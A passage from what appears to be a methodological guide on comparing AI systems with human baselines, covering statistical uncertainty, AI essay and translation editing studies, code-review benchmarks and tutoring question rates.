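The 95% confidence interval, using the t-distribution for eight values, is about 3.5 to 12.5. If the evaluator had treated the AI-to-human and human-to-human columns as unrelated samples, the standard error would have been 5.4, and the same excess could not have been distinguished from chance. Pairing helps because inputs that produce large distances in one column tend to do so in the other.

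The formula assumes that the inputs are independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a version for items that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. If d is the difference on an item, d̄ the average difference and n the number of items, then

clustered standard error = (1/n) × √[Σ over groups of (Σ over items in the group of (d − d̄))²].

On one reading test, this gave a standard error three times as large as the one from the simple formula. Human baselines have a second kind of grouping, because one person often supplies many responses. Suppose ten reviewers each comment on ten code changes, and the differences for the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.3 with each other. The variance of the mean difference is then 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large as it would be if the reviews were independent, so the 100 reviews carry about as much information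 as 27 independent ones.

If the data are grouped both by input and by author, the evaluator can calculate the variance clustered by input, add the variance clustered by author, and subtract the variance clustered by each combination of the two. These formulas are unreliable when there are few groups. The Teacher-Student Chatroom Corpus has only two teachers, so it can't show how an AI differs from English teachers in general, whichever formula is used.

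A mixed model handles both kinds of grouping at once:

score = average + AI effect + input effect + author effect + remaining error.

*New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, recommends mixed models for AI tests. These can give more precise estimates than simple averages but require more assumptions. The report also distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Comparisons with humans are usually about the wider population, for which estimates are more uncertain.

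Collecting several AI responses per input also improves precision. In an example by Miller, answering each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), randomness in models' answers is typically a larger source of error than the choice of questions, so repeats are often worthwhile. Repeats don't count as new inputs, so when resampling the data to estimate uncertainty, the evaluator should draw whole inputs with all their repeats and paraphrases, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does.

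The same paper tests its method on two samples from one model, where the true difference is zero. An evaluator with several human responses per input can run a similar test by treating one randomly chosen response to each input as if it came from an AI. An analysis that often finds a significant difference in this test is flawed.

### Showing that an AI is no worse

A result of "no significant difference" may only mean that the study was small. To show that an AI's work is about as good as a person's, the evaluator sets a *non-inferiority margin* in advance, which is the largest acceptable loss of quality. The AI is non-inferior if the confidence interval excludes any loss as large as the margin. Suppose blinded judges rate the AI 0.10 points below people on a five-point scale, with a confidence interval from 0.25 below to 0.05 above. The AI is non-inferior with a margin of 0.3, but the result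 is inconclusive with a margin of 0.2, so an evaluator who chose the margin after seeing the data could get either answer.

A non-inferiority test suits questions of quality, where being better than people is welcome. To test whether the AI behaves like people, the evaluator needs an equivalence test, which limits how much the AI can differ from them in either direction.

The margin can also depend on how much people disagree with each other. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) replace one human rating per item with an AI's and measure how much the panel's agreement falls. By default, they allow disagreement to rise by 10%. If human agreement is 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, disagreement is 0.4 and the margin is 0.04, so the evaluator must show that the mixed panel's agreement is above 0.56. When human agreement is 0.9, the margin shrinks to 0.01. They tested 18 models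 on 20 datasets, and the AI passed in 35.3% of the 201 combinations they ran, or 47.3% when each model used its best prompt. They advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because there is too little shared judgement for the AI to match.

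## Editing and revising text

Editing is easy to compare with a human baseline because the person and the AI start from the same text, and an evaluator can see every change each made. Abdulhai and colleagues used this comparison to test whether language models preserve a writer's meaning. They had OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku revise the 86 Pittsburgh essays using the experts' comments, then compared each result with the student's own second draft.

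### What the models changed

In plots of the essays' embeddings, the students' revisions moved the essays short distances in many directions. The models' revisions moved them much further, mostly in one direction, into an area where no student's essay had been. gpt-5-mini moved the essays furthest and Claude Haiku least.

The models also replaced far more of the students' words. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the word frequencies of a student's two drafts was typically 0.2 to 0.3, on its scale from 0 to 1. For a general revision, Claude Haiku averaged 0.476, although it changed the meaning least of the three. gpt-5-mini's divergence was nearly three times the students', and many of its revisions exceeded 0.7. (The charts call these figures distances, so they may be square roots of the divergence, but that wouldn't change the order.)

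The students rarely changed how often they used any part of speech by more than 5%, while in general revisions the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60% and used 57 to 90% more adjectives. Much of what the models cut conveyed the writer's own voice. One student joked that self-driving cars might sound like something from *Back to the Future*, and Gemini's expanded version kept only a reference to "futuristic fiction".

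Words with positive associations became 37 to 54% more frequent and words with negative ones 24 to 38% more frequent. Part of this increase arises because the models also cut determiners (words such as "the" and "this") by 25 to 50%, which raises the share of the remaining words. If pronouns and determiners make up a fifth of a text and a model removes half of them, every other kind of word becomes about 11% more frequent, even if the model doesn't change those words.

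Some revisions changed the writer's conclusion. One student wrote that the advantages did not yet outweigh the "persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku, asked to revise for grammar, wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, and that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently and "truly reap their advantages". The new version contradicts itself and drops the student's "perhaps". Abdulhai and colleagues report that models frequently changed conclusions, usually towards support for self-driving cars, but they give only examples and don't count how many of the 86 conclusions changed.

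### One instruction at a time

The models received five different instructions, and the names that Abdulhai and colleagues give them don't always match the wording in the appendix. The results for the birthday essay also vary a lot:

| Name | Key wording | gpt-5-mini's version of the birthday essay |
|---|---|---|
| General | "Revise the essay" | Supports cautious, phased adoption |
| Minimal | "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count" | Still wary, but adds that the accident "has haunted me" |
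| Grammar | "Revise this essay for grammar" | Still wary, with a new closing sentence on benefits and risks |
| Completion | "Finish the rest of the essay" | Supports regulated deployment |
| Expansion | "Expand on the ideas" | Supports regulated deployment, and recalls the mood in the car, where the student never was |

Abdulhai and colleagues describe the minimal instruction as a request for only the necessary corrections, but the prompt asks for a rewrite of about the same length. The models rewrote the text as asked, and with the expert's comments their average word divergence was between 0.57 and 0.62, well above Claude Haiku's 0.476 for a general revision. These results can't show how the models would respond to a request for minimal edits.

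The completion prompt describes the draft as only a first paragraph, but gpt-5-mini's output uses points from throughout the student's essay, so the model had apparently received the whole draft. Asking a model to finish an essay that is already finished is bound to produce a lot of new material.

The grammar prompt is the best test of restraint, since correcting grammar requires no new content. Here the average word divergence depended heavily on whether the model also had the expert's comments:

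| Grammar prompt | Claude Haiku | Gemini 2.5 Flash | gpt-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the expert's comments | 0.320 | 0.375 | 0.479 |
| Without them | 0.189 | 0.252 | 0.284 |

Without the comments, the models changed the wording about as much as the students did when they were free to rewrite. These grammar edits also shifted the meaning much less than the "minimal" rewrites did. In one set of embeddings, the shift was 0.039 for Gemini and 0.051 for gpt-5-mini, compared with 0.347 and 0.240 for the "minimal" prompt.

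The comments probably led to extra changes because they dealt with content, such as an unclear stance or a missing rebuttal, which conflicted with the request to fix the grammar. Another student's essay quotes a warning that hackers would be interested in self-driving cars. In the second draft, the student added a paragraph about what a hacker could do, and gpt-5-mini's grammar edit added a sentence on the same subject. The expert had probably asked for more about hackers. The finding that models change an essay's meaning even when they are supposed to correct its grammar therefore probably applies mainly when the request includes advice about content.

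An AI's response to a grammar request should be compared with the work of a person who corrects only the grammar, not with a student's free revision. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (Uluslu, Gales and colleagues, 2026) uses this baseline. The study took 450 essays by learners of English with nine different native languages, which experts had already corrected with as few changes as possible. The researchers then had gpt-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, correct the grammatical errors, without telling it to limit its edits. They also tested whether GPT-4o could still identify each writer's native language.

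| Version of the essay | Word difference from the expert's correction | Native language identified |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's original | 13.0% | 88.9% |
| Expert's correction | 0% | 85.1% |
| Specialised minimal-edit system | 9.7% | 84.2% |
| gpt-4o-mini, grammar correction | 26.3% | 64.9% |
| gpt-4o-mini, paraphrase | 54.2% | 28.7% |

gpt-4o-mini's corrected essays were twice as far from the experts' versions as the uncorrected originals were. Some of that distance comes from corrections that were different but equally valid. The specialised system, which was built to make few changes, gives a rough idea of how much, and its figure is only 9.7%.

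The experts' corrections barely affected how easily GPT-4o identified the writer's native language, so the clues were mostly not mistakes. They included unusual word choices and phrasing, many of which gpt-4o-mini removed. Its corrections stayed close in meaning to the experts', scoring 0.924 out of a maximum of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity. A model can therefore remove much of a writer's style while leaving the content largely intact.

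### Objections to the essay comparison

The models had to guess what the Pittsburgh students thought about self-driving cars, but a student could state their real position when the expert asked for a clearer one. The student who wrote the birthday essay did so, and the second draft opposes the cars more firmly than the first. Since the student's own revision changed the meaning, a change in meaning alone does not show that a model edited badly.

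A human editor with only the draft and the comments might have guessed as wrongly as gpt-5-mini, so the study can't show that models are worse at this than a hired editor. It does show what may happen when someone pastes a draft into a chatbot, which will lack the same knowledge. The missing knowledge doesn't explain the lost pronouns or joke, because both were in the draft.

Another possibility is that the students, who were volunteers with about an hour to revise, made small edits because they didn't want to do more work. This matters because Abdulhai and colleagues want models to produce what a person would have written with enough time and effort. More diligent students would have changed more, so the measured gap in the amount of editing is probably too large. But there is no obvious reason extra effort would have made 86 people with different opinions all move their essays the same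 way, or write about themselves half as often.

The evidence for a shared direction has weaknesses. The plots use principal component analysis, which picks out the two directions in which the texts vary most. If the models' revisions differ from the students' essays in one consistent way, that difference is likely to become one of the two directions, and the shifts will look more parallel than they are in the full embedding. The comparison is also between 86 student editors and one model at a time, and a single copy-editor who revised all 86 essays would probably change them in similar ways too. Three models from three companies moved the essays in a similar direction, which is stronger evidence because one company's house style can't explain it.

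All the essays are about self-driving cars, so the drift towards supporting them could come from a bias in favour of technology. It could also come from a general preference for moderate positions, which looks like support when the writer was opposed. One sceptical essay fits the second explanation. The student concluded that the cars would be "more of a hindrance to society than a help", and gpt-5-mini's "minimal" version concluded that they "present serious trade-offs". Essays on a single topic can't settle which explanation is right. Each draft also has only one human revision, so the findings apply to averages and not to any single essay.

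Finally, the percentages describe three small commercial models and shouldn't be taken as current, because the models' developers have since released much stronger ones. The identity of one model is also uncertain, because it is labeled Claude 3.5 Haiku in the charts and Claude Haiku 4.5 in the sample essays.

### The essay experiment and the conference reviews

The other two parts of the study deal with people who used AI themselves, but neither has as close a human baseline. In the experiment where people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, 45 wrote without AI and 55 could use gpt-4o-mini. Abdulhai and colleagues divided the 55 into 27 heavy users and 28 light users. The light users said AI had generated less than 40% of their text, and their chat logs supported this.

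An AI judge classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the group without AI (p = 0.017). This is a relative increase, so a share of 30%, for example, would rise to about 51%.

The participants' choice of how heavily to use AI could alone produce a result of this size. Suppose 54 people have access to AI, and 18 of them have no firm opinion and would write a neutral essay with or without it. People without an opinion may be more inclined to let a chatbot write for them, so say that 15 of the 18 become heavy users and 3 light users. If there are 27 heavy users and 27 light users in total, 56% of the heavy users' essays are neutral, compared with 33% in a control group with the same mix of people. The share is 67% higher among heavy users than in the control group, but AI caused none of the difference.

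Selection was probably weaker than this, since the light users' essays had embeddings similar to the control group's. Comparing all 55 people with the 45 controls would remove the problem but dilute any real effect, because half of the 55 used the chatbot little or not at all.

The findings on style are more convincing. Compared with the control group's essays, heavy users' essays contained about half as many pronouns and 33% more adjectives, and relied more on statistics and expert opinion. The models had changed pronouns and adjectives in the same directions in the Pittsburgh essays, which were by different writers on a different topic, so the participants' choices probably don't explain both results.

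For the third part, Abdulhai and colleagues examined peer reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. An automated detector had labelled 21% of about 75,000 reviews as AI-generated. The researchers selected around 9,000 papers that each had one review labelled as human and one as AI.

Both reviews concern the same paper, so its quality can't explain a difference between them. But they come from different people, and those who let an AI write a review may be busier, less expert or more lenient. They may also have chosen the score themselves and left only the writing to the AI. The labels that mark reviews as AI-written can be wrong too, especially for people whose natural style resembles a chatbot's.

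The AI-labelled reviews gave an average score of 4.43 on a scale from 0 to 10, against 4.13 for the human ones. The gap is 0.3 points, or about 7%, although the paper's abstract describes it as a full point. The reviews differed more in what they discussed. For each review, an AI judge picked up to three strengths and three weaknesses from a fixed list. It picked unclear writing as a weakness in about 14% of human reviews and 6% of AI ones, and reproducibility as a strength in about 2% of human reviews and 4% of AI ones. The claim that AI reviews mention reproducibility 136% more often comes from this last difference, which affects only about one review in 40.

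### Needless edits in translation

Editors also have to decide whether a text needs any changes. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026) compares people and models on this decision. In its dataset, people had translated 960 English passages into 54 languages, and human post-editors had then checked the translations. Six open-weight language models received the same first translations, with a prompt to edit a translation "if necessary to improve its quality".

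The human post-editors changed 52.2% of the passages, while the models changed between 87% and 99%, depending on the model. Elsewhere, the paper gives the human figure as 42.8%, but the gap is large with either number. The models had explicit permission to leave a passage alone, so the wording of the prompt is a weak explanation for the gap. One plausible reason is that leaving a good sentence alone saves a person work, while a model has to write out the whole translation either way.

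Most of this extra editing didn't improve the translations, as measured by an automatic score that estimates errors. The human first translations scored 3.02, where lower is better. Edits by the largest Gemma model lowered this to 2.76 at best, but each of the other five models made the average worse, with one raising it to 5.73. The score favours fewer edits, because it compares each translation with the human post-editor's final version, which is often identical to the first translation. Even so, these results give little reason to think that the models were fixing faults that the people had missed.

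Marmonier and colleagues also report that people tended to revise translations that were too literal, while the models tended to revise the more idiomatic ones. These tendencies are statistically reliable but tiny. The correlation between how literal a passage was and whether the editor changed it was 0.03 for people and between −0.07 and −0.11 for the models. The difference in how often people and models edited matters much more than the difference in which passages they chose.

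### Training models on human edit patterns

One remedy for models that edit too much is to reward edits that are more like those people make. Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on online arguments that were abusive, overemotional or hard to follow. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to suggest edits that an author could accept or reject one by one.

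An edit counted as human-like if it passed three automatic tests. It had to keep the sentence's meaning roughly the same, make the sentence no less fluent, and have a sequence of kept, deleted, added and substituted words that resembled those in human edits. The researchers based the tests mainly on a collection of 172,692 edits that people had made to Wikipedia, Wikinews and scientific papers. The model received a reward for the share of its edits that passed, and another if those edits made the whole argument more appropriate.

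On 225 new arguments, 66.9% of the trained model's edits passed all three tests, compared with 54.3% before training and 61.8% for GPT-5. Some improvement was expected, because the same tests were used as the reward in training. Human raters saw a much smaller difference, giving the trained model's edits 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness and the untrained model's 4.42, and only the gain in fluency was statistically significant. The choice of reference humans is also questionable, since people who tidy encyclopaedia articles may edit differently from someone toning down an angry argument.

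According to an automatic classifier, one round of restrained, human-like editing made 42.2% of the arguments appropriate, compared with 89.8% for a version of the model that was rewarded only for appropriateness. Ziegenbein and colleagues then ran the human-like model repeatedly on its own output. After 11 rounds of editing, its success rate had risen by 24 percentage points.

Raters compared four versions of 100 arguments for overall quality and ranked the 11-round version first in 82% of cases. By that round, however, the arguments had drifted further from their original meaning, and the share of edits that passed as human-like had fallen by 29 percentage points.

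In *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification*, Wu, Arase and Nagata (2026) worked on simplifying texts for language learners. They specified the kinds of edits they wanted, had an AI judge choose the best and worst of several AI simplifications, and trained small models to prefer the better ones. They then compared the results with simplifications by human experts.

Untrained models tended to cut too much. In articles for learners of English, deletions made up 47.4% of the experts' edits but 64.8% of those by Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. Training reduced Qwen's share to 43.0%. GPT-5 cut too little with a basic prompt, and deletions made up about 26% of its edits.

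Even when models matched the experts' mix of edits, they mostly made different edits. Wu and colleagues checked whether the models had replaced the same words as the experts, counting a partial overlap as a match. On a 0-to-1 scale combining precision and recall, the trained models scored only 0.22 to 0.24, and GPT-5 scored 0.26 to 0.27. For explanations added to news articles, no model reached 0.1. These scores may understate how well the models did, because each article had only one expert version, and a second expert might also have chosen different words to replace.

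For the news articles, Wu and colleagues could also train the same models directly on about 1,700 professional simplifications. The models' share of deletions came within 2 percentage points of the professionals' share, and their share of added explanations came within 1.5 points. Training with the AI judge left gaps of up to 5.1 and 3.0 points. So when enough examples of human editing exist, training on them teaches a model the right mix of edits at least as well as training with an AI judge.

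## Reviewing code

On sites such as GitHub, a developer proposes a change to a project by opening a *pull request*, a request for the maintainers to merge the change into the main code. Reviewers read the changed lines and leave *review comments* to report bugs, ask questions or suggest different code.

An evaluator can compare human and AI reviewers by observing what each does in ordinary projects, or by having an AI review a change that people have already reviewed. Observation provides far more data, but only the second method gives both the same input.

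### Observing reviewers at work

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) uses 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. Each conversation is about one block of changed code. People started 44.3% of them, and AI agents such as GitHub Copilot and CodeRabbit started the rest. A language model sorted the opening comments by purpose, and its labels closely matched a researcher's on a sample of 383 (kappa of 0.85).

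More than 95% of the AI agents' comments suggested an improvement or reported a defect. About half of people's comments suggested improvements. When people reviewed other people's code, 31% of their comments were attempts to understand it, such as "Why are we removing the MockTokenCredential in playback?" Another 4 to 6% passed on knowledge, such as where the project keeps a similar piece of code.

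Reviewers can also attach replacement code for the author to accept. Authors adopted 56.5% of the suggestions from people but only 16.6% of those from the AI agents. The gap was about as wide for suggestions that improved code (59.2% against 16.8%) and for those that fixed defects (53.7% against 16.7%), so it isn't explained by people and agents making different types of suggestion.

Authors adopted about 14,600 of the AI agents' 88,011 suggestions and 14,500 of the 25,673 made by people. People's adoption rate was more than three times as high, but that doesn't necessarily make their suggestions three times as good. People attached replacement code in only a fifth of their conversations, perhaps when they were fairly sure of the fix, while the AI agents did so in more than half of theirs.

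Adoption is also a poor measure of whether a reviewer found a real problem. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted if the author edited the same line, the new code resembled the suggestion more than the original, and the edit survived in the merged version. Of the 383 unadopted AI suggestions they examined, 28.7% were wrong, but in 24.0% of cases the developer had fixed the problem in another way.

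The people and the AI agents in the study reviewed different changes, so it is not a counterfactual comparison. The human reviews go back to 2022, but Copilot's are counted only from May 2025. Who reviews a change also depends on who wrote it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-written pull requests on GitHub get no review, and that other AI agents do most of the reviewing on the rest. Within the same projects, people were more likely to comment on human-written pull requests.

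Developers may also treat the two kinds of reviewer differently. Ignoring a maintainer can stop a change from being merged, while ignoring a bot usually has no consequence. Between 85 and 87% of the conversations that AI agents started ended without a reply. If developers would have adopted the same suggestions more often from a maintainer, part of the adoption gap reflects the reviewer's standing in the project. The study also identifies AI only by account name, so it misses comments that people pasted from a chatbot.

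### Replaying the same change

In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) gave AI models pull requests that people had already reviewed and measured what share of the reviewers' concerns the models also raised. The dataset, released in March 2026, has 350 pull requests from 65 projects, and each pull request has at least two substantial human comments. The pull requests come from the six months just before Kumar froze the dataset, so models are less likely to have memorised them than the older fixes in SWE-bench Verified, but AI is more likely to have helped write the code or the reviews.

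To limit contamination, Kumar's software checks each reviewer's account name against a list of known AI tools and looks for signs of AI in the text, such as several headings or a table. It drops a pull request from the dataset if more than 30% of the comments appear to come from AI. For the pull requests it keeps, the answer key probably leaves out the AI comments it detects, because each record has a field for AI comments removed.

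Removing bot comments doesn't restore what people would have said without them. If a bot has already reported a missing check, a human reviewer has little reason to repeat the point. Removing the bot's comment then removes the point from the answer key, and a model that raises it gets no credit.

Kumar tested three levels of context. The lowest has the changed lines and a short summary of them, the middle one adds related code, and the highest adds outlines of the project's tests. The highest level holds only about 2,500 tokens (fragments of words), compared with 2,000 for the lowest, though Kumar likens it to working with the whole project open. The average change adds 218 lines and removes 63, and the software leaves out any file that doesn't fit whole, so some of the human comments may be about code that wasn't in the model's input.

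The published results cover 100 of the 350 pull requests. With the least context, GPT-4o-mini found 21% of the issues that people had raised and DeepSeek V3 found 31%. The other six models (GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Large 3, Mistral Small and Llama 3.3 70B) fell between them. The paper's abstract gives the range as 15 to 31%, but its results table has no figure below 21%. Every model scored lower overall with the most context than with the least. All eight have much stronger successors, so these figures do not show what AI reviewers can do now.

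The prompt also limited recall by asking for four to six issues. Each AI comment could match only one human comment, so a model that made six comments on a change with ten human ones could match at most 60% of them. Based on earlier research, Kumar suggests that a second human reviewer might find 50 to 70% of the first one's points, but did not measure this. It's therefore unclear how much of the models' shortfall is ordinary variation between human reviewers.

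### What counts as finding the same problem

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, turned 234 human comments into automated tests that the original code fails and the corrected code passes. An AI tool reviews the original code, and a separate coding agent revises the code according to the tool's comments. The tool gets credit if the revised code passes the tests, without any direct comparison between its comments and the human ones.

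Four tools (Claude Code, Codex, Devin Review and PR-Agent) each identified between 20.1% and 32.1% of the concerns human reviewers had raised, and together they identified 41.5%. The paper lists human reviewers at 100% only because the tests come from their own comments, so a second group of people would have scored lower.

The tests can be very strict. In one project, a developer had limited some text entries to 200 characters, and a reviewer recommended a field type with no limit. Claude Code flagged the same limit but suggested raising it to 400. It got no credit because the test checks for the reviewer's field type. Most of the tests (82%) inspect the code's text or structure in this way instead of running it.

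The researchers also had to discard comments they couldn't test, keeping 18% of the original 1,313. They removed questions, general discussion, and comments that later steps couldn't handle. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about questions, which make up nearly a third of people's comments in the observational study.

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, used human judges to match comments and found much lower recall. They studied agent instruction files, which specify how AI coding agents should behave in a project, such as which commands to run and which folders to leave alone. No automatic test can show whether such an instruction is wise. Two coders checked each concern the human reviewers had raised against the project, the discussion and what the author did next, and removed 25 mistaken ones.

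This left 1,912 concerns on 446 changes that the researchers could reconstruct as they stood at the time of review. Three AI tools then reviewed each change with access to the whole project:

| Tool | Model | Human concerns recovered | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 75 | 3.9% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 | 3.2% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 25 | 1.3% |
| Any of the three | | 132 | 6.9% |

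To count a match, a judge had to quote an unbroken passage of the AI's review that raised the same concern as a person had and pointed in the same direction. The wording and the proposed fix could differ, so Claude Code's comment about the 200-character limit would probably have counted. Praise, neutral description, related but different concerns, and valid points that no person had raised did not count.

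The type of concern may explain part of the low recall. About a third of the human concerns (648) were that something was missing from the file. A file can lack many things, so two people asked what to add might well give different answers. But this can't explain why the tools together recovered only one of 146 complaints that an instruction was trivial.

The tools may also have been doing a different job from the one they were scored on. Yang and colleagues ran each product's ordinary review command, and nearly a third of Codex's reviews were under 600 characters. In the larger collection from which the changes came, 69% of pull requests also changed other files. A tool that commented only on the code would score nothing, because the answer key covers only the instruction file. Asking the tools specifically about the instructions would show how much of the gap is due to this.

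Authors acted on 71% of the concerns that all three tools missed, compared with 55% of those that at least one tool caught, so the missed concerns were not trivial. The coders treated an author's action as evidence that a concern was sound, which partly explains the 71%, but they did this for both groups.

Replaying an old review can make a tool's answer look wrong when the facts have changed since the review. In one possible example, a reviewer had confirmed that Java 21 was the current long-term support version of the programming language, while Codex and Claude Code both said it was Java 25. Yang and colleagues call this an invention, but Java 25 became a long-term support version in September 2025, so the tools may have named the version that was current when they ran instead of when the review took place.

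### The incomplete answer key

All these recall figures use the human comments as the full list of what a reviewer should find. The AI's recall falls when it misses a valid point that the person raised, but a valid point that only the AI raised adds nothing to its recall and counts as a false alarm in precision. The method therefore can't show that the AI reviewed the code better than the person did.

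Take the earlier example in which an AI makes eight comments on a code change and three of them match a human reviewer's. Suppose that four of the other five are also valid and one is wrong. Then

- apparent precision = 3/8 = 37.5%
- true precision = (3 + 4)/8 = 87.5%.

A developer who relied on the first figure might train the AI to stop making the four valid comments.

An equally good human reviewer could score just as low. Suppose a change has 20 problems worth raising, and two reviewers each find five of them at random. On average they will have 1.25 in common, so each will appear to have a recall and precision of 25% when scored against the other, even though every problem they raised was worth raising. This is within the range of the four tools' recall in the test-based benchmark. Real reviewers overlap more than this because some problems are obvious, but a recall of 25% still isn't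 enough to show that a reviewer is poor.

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues found direct evidence that unmatched AI comments are often sound. They examined 92 of the four tools' comments on six pull requests and judged 77 (84%) useful. The sample is small, and they didn't rate human comments in the same way.

Recent answer keys may be even less complete. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracks human review in open-source AI research projects. By June 2026, human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 46% of their early-2024 level for changes with no sign of AI use, and to 36% for changes made with AI. If people now comment on fewer of the problems in a change, an AI's apparent precision will fall even if its reviews stay the same.

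### Finding more bugs and raising more false alarms

An evaluator can also build the answer key from bugs that came to light later. For *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) started with bug fixes from SWE-bench and traced the faulty lines back to the pull request that introduced them. They then used a language model to remove bugs that a careful reviewer could not reasonably have caught. The projects had merged these changes, so their reviewers presumably missed the bugs. The benchmark therefore tests whether an AI catches bugs that people overlooked, although a model may remember some of them from training.

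The researchers tested two OpenAI models on 174 manually checked bugs. Each model reviewed the changes once, then again with a method that told it to look for bugs it had missed and refine its comments. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the comments into those that found the known bug, other valid suggestions, and noise. The comment counts below are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages.

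| Model and method | Known bugs found | Comments | Noise | Precision | Useful comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one pass | 47 | 1,320 | 220 | 3.6% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.2, repeated search | 57 | 1,120 | 380 | 5.1% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5-mini, one pass | 32 | 910 | 230 | 3.5% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, repeated search | 48 | 1,500 | 790 | 3.2% | 47.7% |

Searching again helped both models find more bugs, but it also produced more spurious comments. GPT-5.2 found ten more bugs and made about 160 more spurious comments, or 16 for each extra bug. GPT-5-mini made about 35 for each extra bug. Whether the extra bugs justify the extra comments depends on the software. A team that maintains a payment system might accept them, while a small volunteer project might start to ignore the tool altogether.

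The table also contains a real example of the incomplete answer key. In one pass, GPT-5.2 had a precision of 3.6%, yet the AI judge considered 83.6% of its comments useful. Each change has only one known bug, and the model made between seven and eight comments per change, so its precision could not have exceeded about 13% even if it had found every bug. But the 83.6% figure depends on how lenient the judge was.

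### Pooling the comments

A better method is to pool the human and AI comments and have experts judge each one without knowing who made it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AACR-Bench*, came close to this with 200 pull requests in ten programming languages. They extracted 391 issues from the original human reviews and had six AI models generate more comments. About 80 software engineers checked the results, and at least two independently reviewed each comment. The engineers accepted 1,114 further issues, so the original human reviews contained only 26% of the valid issues in the final list.

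Even this list is probably far from complete. Of the issues on it, 1,027 were found by only one of the six models, 107 by two, and 11 by three. Because the models' findings overlapped so little, another reviewer would probably find many more issues.

Pooling also biases results towards the models that contributed to the list. Zhang, Yu and colleagues then tested five of the same six models against the list, and GPT-5.2 reached a recall of 47% in one setting. Because AI comments made up 74% of the list, that figure mostly measures whether a model finds what it and similar models found before. It is a poor measure of how many human concerns the model recovers, which needs a separate figure.

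The paper uses "double-blind" to mean that two people judged each comment independently. It doesn't say whether they knew which comments came from AI. Hiding the source takes some work, because AI comments are easy to recognise. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, AI comments were much harder to read than human ones and usually combined a criticism with a fix.

An evaluator could improve on this design as follows:

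1. Give the AI the version of the code that the people reviewed, along with the same description and access to the project. Get reviews from at least two people who work without AI and can't see each other's comments.
2. Rewrite every comment as a plain statement of one problem, in the same style, and check that the meaning has survived. Merge duplicates but keep a private record of who raised each point.
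3. Shuffle the statements and add a few that are known to be wrong, to test whether the experts accept anything plausible.
4. Have at least two experts who know the project judge each statement separately. They should decide whether it is correct, and whether it is important enough to raise before the merge.
5. Report the share of each reviewer's points that were valid, the share of all valid points that each reviewer found, and how far the reviewers overlapped.

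The experts need to judge the human comments too, because people also make mistakes and because experts may be stricter in a study than in ordinary work. METR's maintainers were stricter in its study, where they rejected about a third of the human changes that their projects had already merged. In the example with eight AI comments, suppose the experts accept seven of the AI's points and all five of the human reviewer's, and three of these points appear in both sets. There are then nine valid points, of which the AI found seven (78%) and the person five (56%). Under the original answer key, recall would have been 60% for the AI and 100% for the person.

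A question such as "Why are we removing this?" is neither correct nor incorrect, so the experts could instead judge whether the author ought to answer it before the merge. If the evaluator left questions out, the comparison would ignore a large part of human reviewing that AI reviewers seldom do.

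## Tutoring

An evaluator comparing tutors has to assess the questions they ask, because a question is often the tutor's whole reply. A tutor who asks a child to explain an answer learns where the mistake came from and gives the child a chance to notice it. Some of the first comparisons between people and language models in conversation therefore measured how often each asked questions.

### Questions in recorded conversations

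In their 2023 replay study, Shaikh and colleagues used 100 conversations from each of three collections: English lessons in the Teacher-Student Chatroom Corpus, chats offering emotional support, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. GPT-3.5 wrote a reply for each of the expert's turns (the expert was the teacher, supporter or persuader), and GPT-4 checked both that reply and the expert's for clarifications, follow-ups and acknowledgements. A clarification checks what the other person meant, a follow-up asks for more information, and an acknowledgement, such as "I see", only signals understanding.

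| Share of turns with each move | Person | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| English lessons: follow-up | 12.0% | 11.6% |
| English lessons: acknowledgement | 16.6% | 5.7% |
| English lessons: clarification | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Emotional support: follow-up | 27.9% | 10.8% |
| Emotional support: acknowledgement | 12.9% | 1.1% |
| Emotional support: clarification | 3.1% | 0% |
| Persuasion: follow-up | 8.2% | 1.7% |
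| Persuasion: acknowledgement | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| Persuasion: clarification | 0.3% | 0% |

In the lessons, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions almost as often as the teachers, but mostly at different moments. Cohen's kappa between the teachers and the model was only 0.17. In 1,000 turns, the teachers would ask about 120 follow-up questions and GPT-3.5 about 116, but this kappa implies that only about 31 would come at the same point, compared with 14 by chance. An evaluator who compared only the rates would have concluded that the model questioned students much as a teacher does.

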